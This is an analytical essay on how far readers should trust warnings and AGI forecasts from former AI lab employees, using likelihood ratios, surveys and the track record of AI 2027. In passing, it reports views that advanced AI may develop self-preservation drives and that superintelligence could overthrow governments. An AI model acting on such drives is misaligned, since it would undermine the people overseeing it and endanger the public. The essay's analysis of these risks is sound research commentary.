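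Someone who sees one viral thread learns only that at least one person has given a warning. That is practically certain if staff have good grounds, and still 98% likely if they don't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.02, so the thread should barely change the reader's mind.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, reasons similarly about forecasts from inside the labs. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) notes that some company researchers the group respects expected AI to automate AI research even sooner than the group did. The group gave this only a little weight, because many other researchers expected a longer wait. The early forecasts were still weak evidence for early automation, because if nobody at the companies had expected it soon, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

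The number of warnings is much more informative than the existence of one. If people decide to speak independently and at a steady average rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of seeing exactly *k* warnings when the average is λ is λ^k × e^(−λ) / *k*!. Dividing the probability for an average of 20 by the probability for an average of four gives

likelihood ratio = (20/4)^k × e^(−(20 − 4)) = 5^k / e^16

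Since e^16 is about 8.9 million, the ratio starts out tiny and each further warning multiplies it by five.

| What the reader learns about the year | Likelihood ratio for good grounds | Belief of a reader who started at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one warning | 1.02 | 20.3% |
| 5 independent warnings | 1 to 2,800 | Under 0.01% |
| 10 independent warnings | 1.1 | 22% |
| 15 independent warnings | 3,400 to 1 | 99.9% |
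| 15 warnings in three groups of five | 5 to 1 | 56% |

In this example, five warnings in a year are strong evidence that the lab has no serious problems, because a lab with serious problems would almost never produce so few. Five might still look damning in the newspapers, and it is one more than the expected number for a lab without serious problems.

The last row of the table assumes that warnings always come from groups of five colleagues who persuaded one another to speak out. The 15 warnings then count as three groups, and the expected number of groups is 4 with good grounds and 0.8 without. This reduces the ratio from 3,400 to 5^3 / e^3.2, or about 5.

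The enormous ratios also depend on knowing the two rates. If the averages were ten and eight, 15 fully independent warnings would have a ratio of less than 4. Nobody knows the real averages. AIWI lists 22 whistleblower cases covering seven AI and technology companies, and has summarised 16 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026 about safety risks and leadership at Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The count of 16 is useful, though some of these cases may not be public warnings. But there is no figure for how many such cases four careful companies of the same size would have produced.

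### Silence and independence

The example assumes that the reader has counted every warning, including the ones the press ignored. In practice, people hear about the famous speakers and the dramatic letters. The number of people who left without warning anyone also matters. Fifteen warnings from 30 departing staff would be alarming, while 15 from 1,000 might be what any company should expect. Contracts and fear keep some people quiet, so their silence doesn't necessarily mean they had no concerns, but a reader who ignores the silent people will overestimate the danger.

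Timing is one way to check whether warnings are independent. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks wrote their posts in reply to Coxon's thread, so the thread affected when they spoke. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his essay three days before the thread, so the thread can't have prompted it. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer.

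People can speak independently and still have got their beliefs from the same place. Coxon had worked at Pachocki's company until that summer, and researchers at both labs read many of the same papers. Two warnings are more independent when the speakers saw different evidence, for instance if one worked on security and the other on testing models for deception. They are also more independent if the speakers disagreed about AI risk before they joined.

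### Surveys of lab staff

An anonymous survey of a random sample of a lab's staff would avoid most of these problems. People who aren't worried would count as much as people who are, and nobody would have to resign to take part. No lab seems to have published a survey like this about extinction risk.

AIWI has come closest with an anonymous survey, designed with Coventry University and open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks whether staff know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up and how companies handle what they hear. To keep out impostors, it includes trivial questions that only someone inside these companies could answer. AIWI has promised a report, but staff choose whether to take part, and people with a complaint are more likely to fill in a whistleblower group's questionnaire.

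Labs could ask their staff how likely they think it is that AI will kill everyone, since they already survey them on other subjects. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI had made their coding about four times faster, and the AI Futures Project used this figure in its forecasts after adjusting for likely exaggeration. Anthropic has also based a safety judgement on a staff survey. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the company's models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomy, so it relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff to conclude that its model couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers.

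*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 1,134 signatories of the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development as of 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Dividing each company's figure by the number of people there who could have signed would give a rough minimum for the share who agreed with the letter. The true share could be much higher, because some people who agree never sign anything. However, the letter was about slowing down, which someone can support without expecting extinction.

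A proper survey could also test Marks's claim that more senior staff are more concerned. If he is right, concern may grow with knowledge, or people who were concerned from the start may have been promoted. Surveying the same people every year would help separate these explanations.

### How far experts disagree about extinction

A former employee's estimate of extinction risk is one opinion from a very wide range. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Field (2025) quotes both figures in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and tries to explain the gap. He also cites an AI Impacts survey in which roughly 40% of machine learning researchers gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. So Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% isn't a fringe view, although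 it covers only the next decade.

Field surveyed 111 people who had published research or worked in machine learning, and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a controllable tool, and tends to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn a misbehaving system off, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. The other sees AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent, and expects advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. These are partly disagreements about how AI will work, so experiments could settle some of them.

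On a scale where 5 means strong agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. If most warnings come from former safety staff, readers are hearing from the most worried group. Ordinary industry engineers may be a little less worried than professors, which is the opposite of what a reader of resignation letters would expect.

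The survey is weak evidence for comparing groups. Only about one in ten people Field emailed took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The published percentages and averages suggest about 14 respondents worked in industry and seven or eight in safety. The "industry" category also covers far more than the frontier labs.

More people, about 77%, agreed with the milder statement that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought the risks were overstated.

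Field also found that the least concerned people knew least about the ideas behind AI safety. Among respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. He takes these results as a sign that experts need better explanations. That could be right, but people already worried are also more likely to read about safety, and people who find the first few arguments silly tend to stop reading.

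### Factual claims that could be checked

Former employees' claims about what happened inside their companies have proved fairly accurate. Leike's is the best documented. He wrote that his team had "sometimes" struggled for computing power, which turned out to be an understatement. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to the 20% OpenAI had publicly promised. Managers also routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity. In April 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

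Some of the details are less clear. The promise covered four years, and one source said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or very little until the final year, in which case OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise when it closed the team. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start and disputed that it had got worse after the fight over Sam Altman's job. The sources were anonymous, and any who had been on the team shared its complaint. But none of this contradicts what Leike said.

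Leopold Aschenbrenner's complaint about OpenAI's weak security also looks right. William Saunders later gave the Senate a similar account under his own name. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and stolen details about its technology, and that OpenAI hadn't told the public. Two years later, the AI Futures Project judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was secure against current AI agents, so neither deserved a security rating meant to cover cybercrime gangs and disgruntled staff, though it said the models themselves might be better protected. The AI Futures Project is Kokotajlo's group, however, so its judgement is partly one former OpenAI employee agreeing with another.

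Saunders's claim that he or hundreds of other engineers could have stolen GPT-4 is harder to confirm. No outsider has published a test of OpenAI's defences from those years. His account and Aschenbrenner's support each other, but the two men worked on the same team and may have known about the same weaknesses.

Kokotajlo's second-hand claim about GPT-4 in India held up too. These cases make a good record, but they are the ones that attracted investigative reporters, who prefer stories that check out. A false claim that no reporter could confirm would probably have gone unrecorded. Calculating how often former lab staff are right would require a list of every specific allegation they have made, including the obscure ones.

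### Forecasts about AI progress

Forecasts are harder to score because the best-known ones haven't reached their deadlines. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) records Dario Amodei's. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, and Field gives the median answer from AI Impacts' research. The table lists these alongside forecasts by former employees. The definitions vary, but all concern AI at least roughly as capable as human experts.

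| Who | Forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, former employee | AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" | June 2024 |
| Saunders, former employee | AGI in as little as three years | September 2024 |
| Kokotajlo, former employee | Even chance of AGI by 2028 | April 2025 |
| Amodei, executive | "Powerful AI" as early as 2026 or 2027 | 2025 |
| Machine learning researchers | 10% chance by 2027 | Survey of 2,778 |
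| Machine learning researchers | Median answer of 2061 | AI Impacts survey |

Former employees and executives predicted that this kind of AI would arrive decades sooner than the typical researcher expected, and progress in 2026 has made the shorter forecasts look much closer to right. But Amodei's forecast was at least as aggressive as the former employees'. The forecasts therefore differ between people who have worked at frontier labs and people who mostly haven't, and leaving a lab seems to make little difference.

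Executives' forecasts can seem too aggressive even to other people who expect rapid progress. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of Anthropic's prediction coming true at around 6%. One of Amodei's earlier forecasts can now be checked. In 2023 he warned Congress that AI could help people create biological weapons within two or three years. By early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved their models to higher categories of biological risk. This supports his forecast, although the companies assessed their own models and no one is publicly known to have used AI to make such a weapon.

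### The record of *AI 2027*

The most detailed forecast by a former employee is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI among its sources, along with trend extrapolation, war games, expert feedback and earlier successful forecasts.

One of those earlier forecasts was Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described it as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. That assessment is generous, and it comes from a co-author of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo wrote the post about a year before OpenAI hired him, so any talent he has for forecasting didn't come from working there.

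His past AGI forecasts support the same conclusion. According to his group's reconstruction, his median (the date by which he thought AGI had an even chance of arriving) was around 2070 in 2018, 2029 by 2021, and 2027 in the year he joined OpenAI. Almost all of the change came before he had any inside information. His co-author Eli Lifland, a forecaster rather than a former lab employee, also moved his forecast, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 by April 2025.

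In February 2026 the group marked its own predictions for 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The results for individual predictions were mixed:

- AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, barely above the 72% at the time of the prediction.
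- The leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The lead was closer to zero to two months.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion. It reached about $20 billion.

The scenario's revenue forecast was slightly low, but closer than most forecasters'. Respondents to an AI Digest survey, whose results Epoch AI helped to analyse, predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual combined revenue. They also overestimated progress on the software test, expecting a score of 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual score was 81%. The scenario's errors on these two measures were similar to the respondents' or smaller. This is a very small comparison, but it is one of the few between a former employee's forecasts and other people's.

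By August the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of actual progress to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It thought the early 2026 section, on coding automation, had been very accurate. The mid-2026 section was less accurate. China hadn't merged its AI projects into one national effort, and a survey measure of how much the public cared about AI had shown no progress, which the group called its biggest error. The group chose the measures and graded itself, but it also published its misses, which few other forecasters have done.

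Journalists made the revisions look more dramatic than they were. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his prediction, and some implied that he had once been confident about 2027. He had considered 2027 the single most likely year, but his median when he published was 2028, so the move to the end of 2030 was a delay of two or three years.

The forecasts then moved back to earlier dates. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance by November, and the other versions had given it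 even less. The team now expects AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

The model was badly wrong, and it erred toward too little alarm. Changing a forecast after surprising evidence is reasonable, but a date that can move back by three years and forward again within two is too unstable to plan around. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people are reacting too quickly. He had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but has since become less comfortable with his position there. He argues that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon outperform experts in every other field, where collecting the necessary data may be slow. He also thinks that much of the acceleration may come from the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments.

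### What the next deadlines can show

The deadlines in several warnings will pass by the end of 2027. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", as quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI: OpenAI’s ‘Alien Mind’ Essay*. This warning has a date, but "could" makes it compatible with any outcome. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, was more precise in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

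Even a precise forecast is limited evidence of a forecaster's judgement, because forecasters who disagree widely often both allow for either result. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave a chance of more than 50% that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, gave about 20%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio in favour of Kokotajlo's judgement will be only a little over 2.5, and if it doesn't, the ratio in favour of Erdil's will be a little over 1.6. To learn whether working at a lab makes people better forecasters, someone would have to score dozens of predictions by former employees, professors and executives on the same questions.
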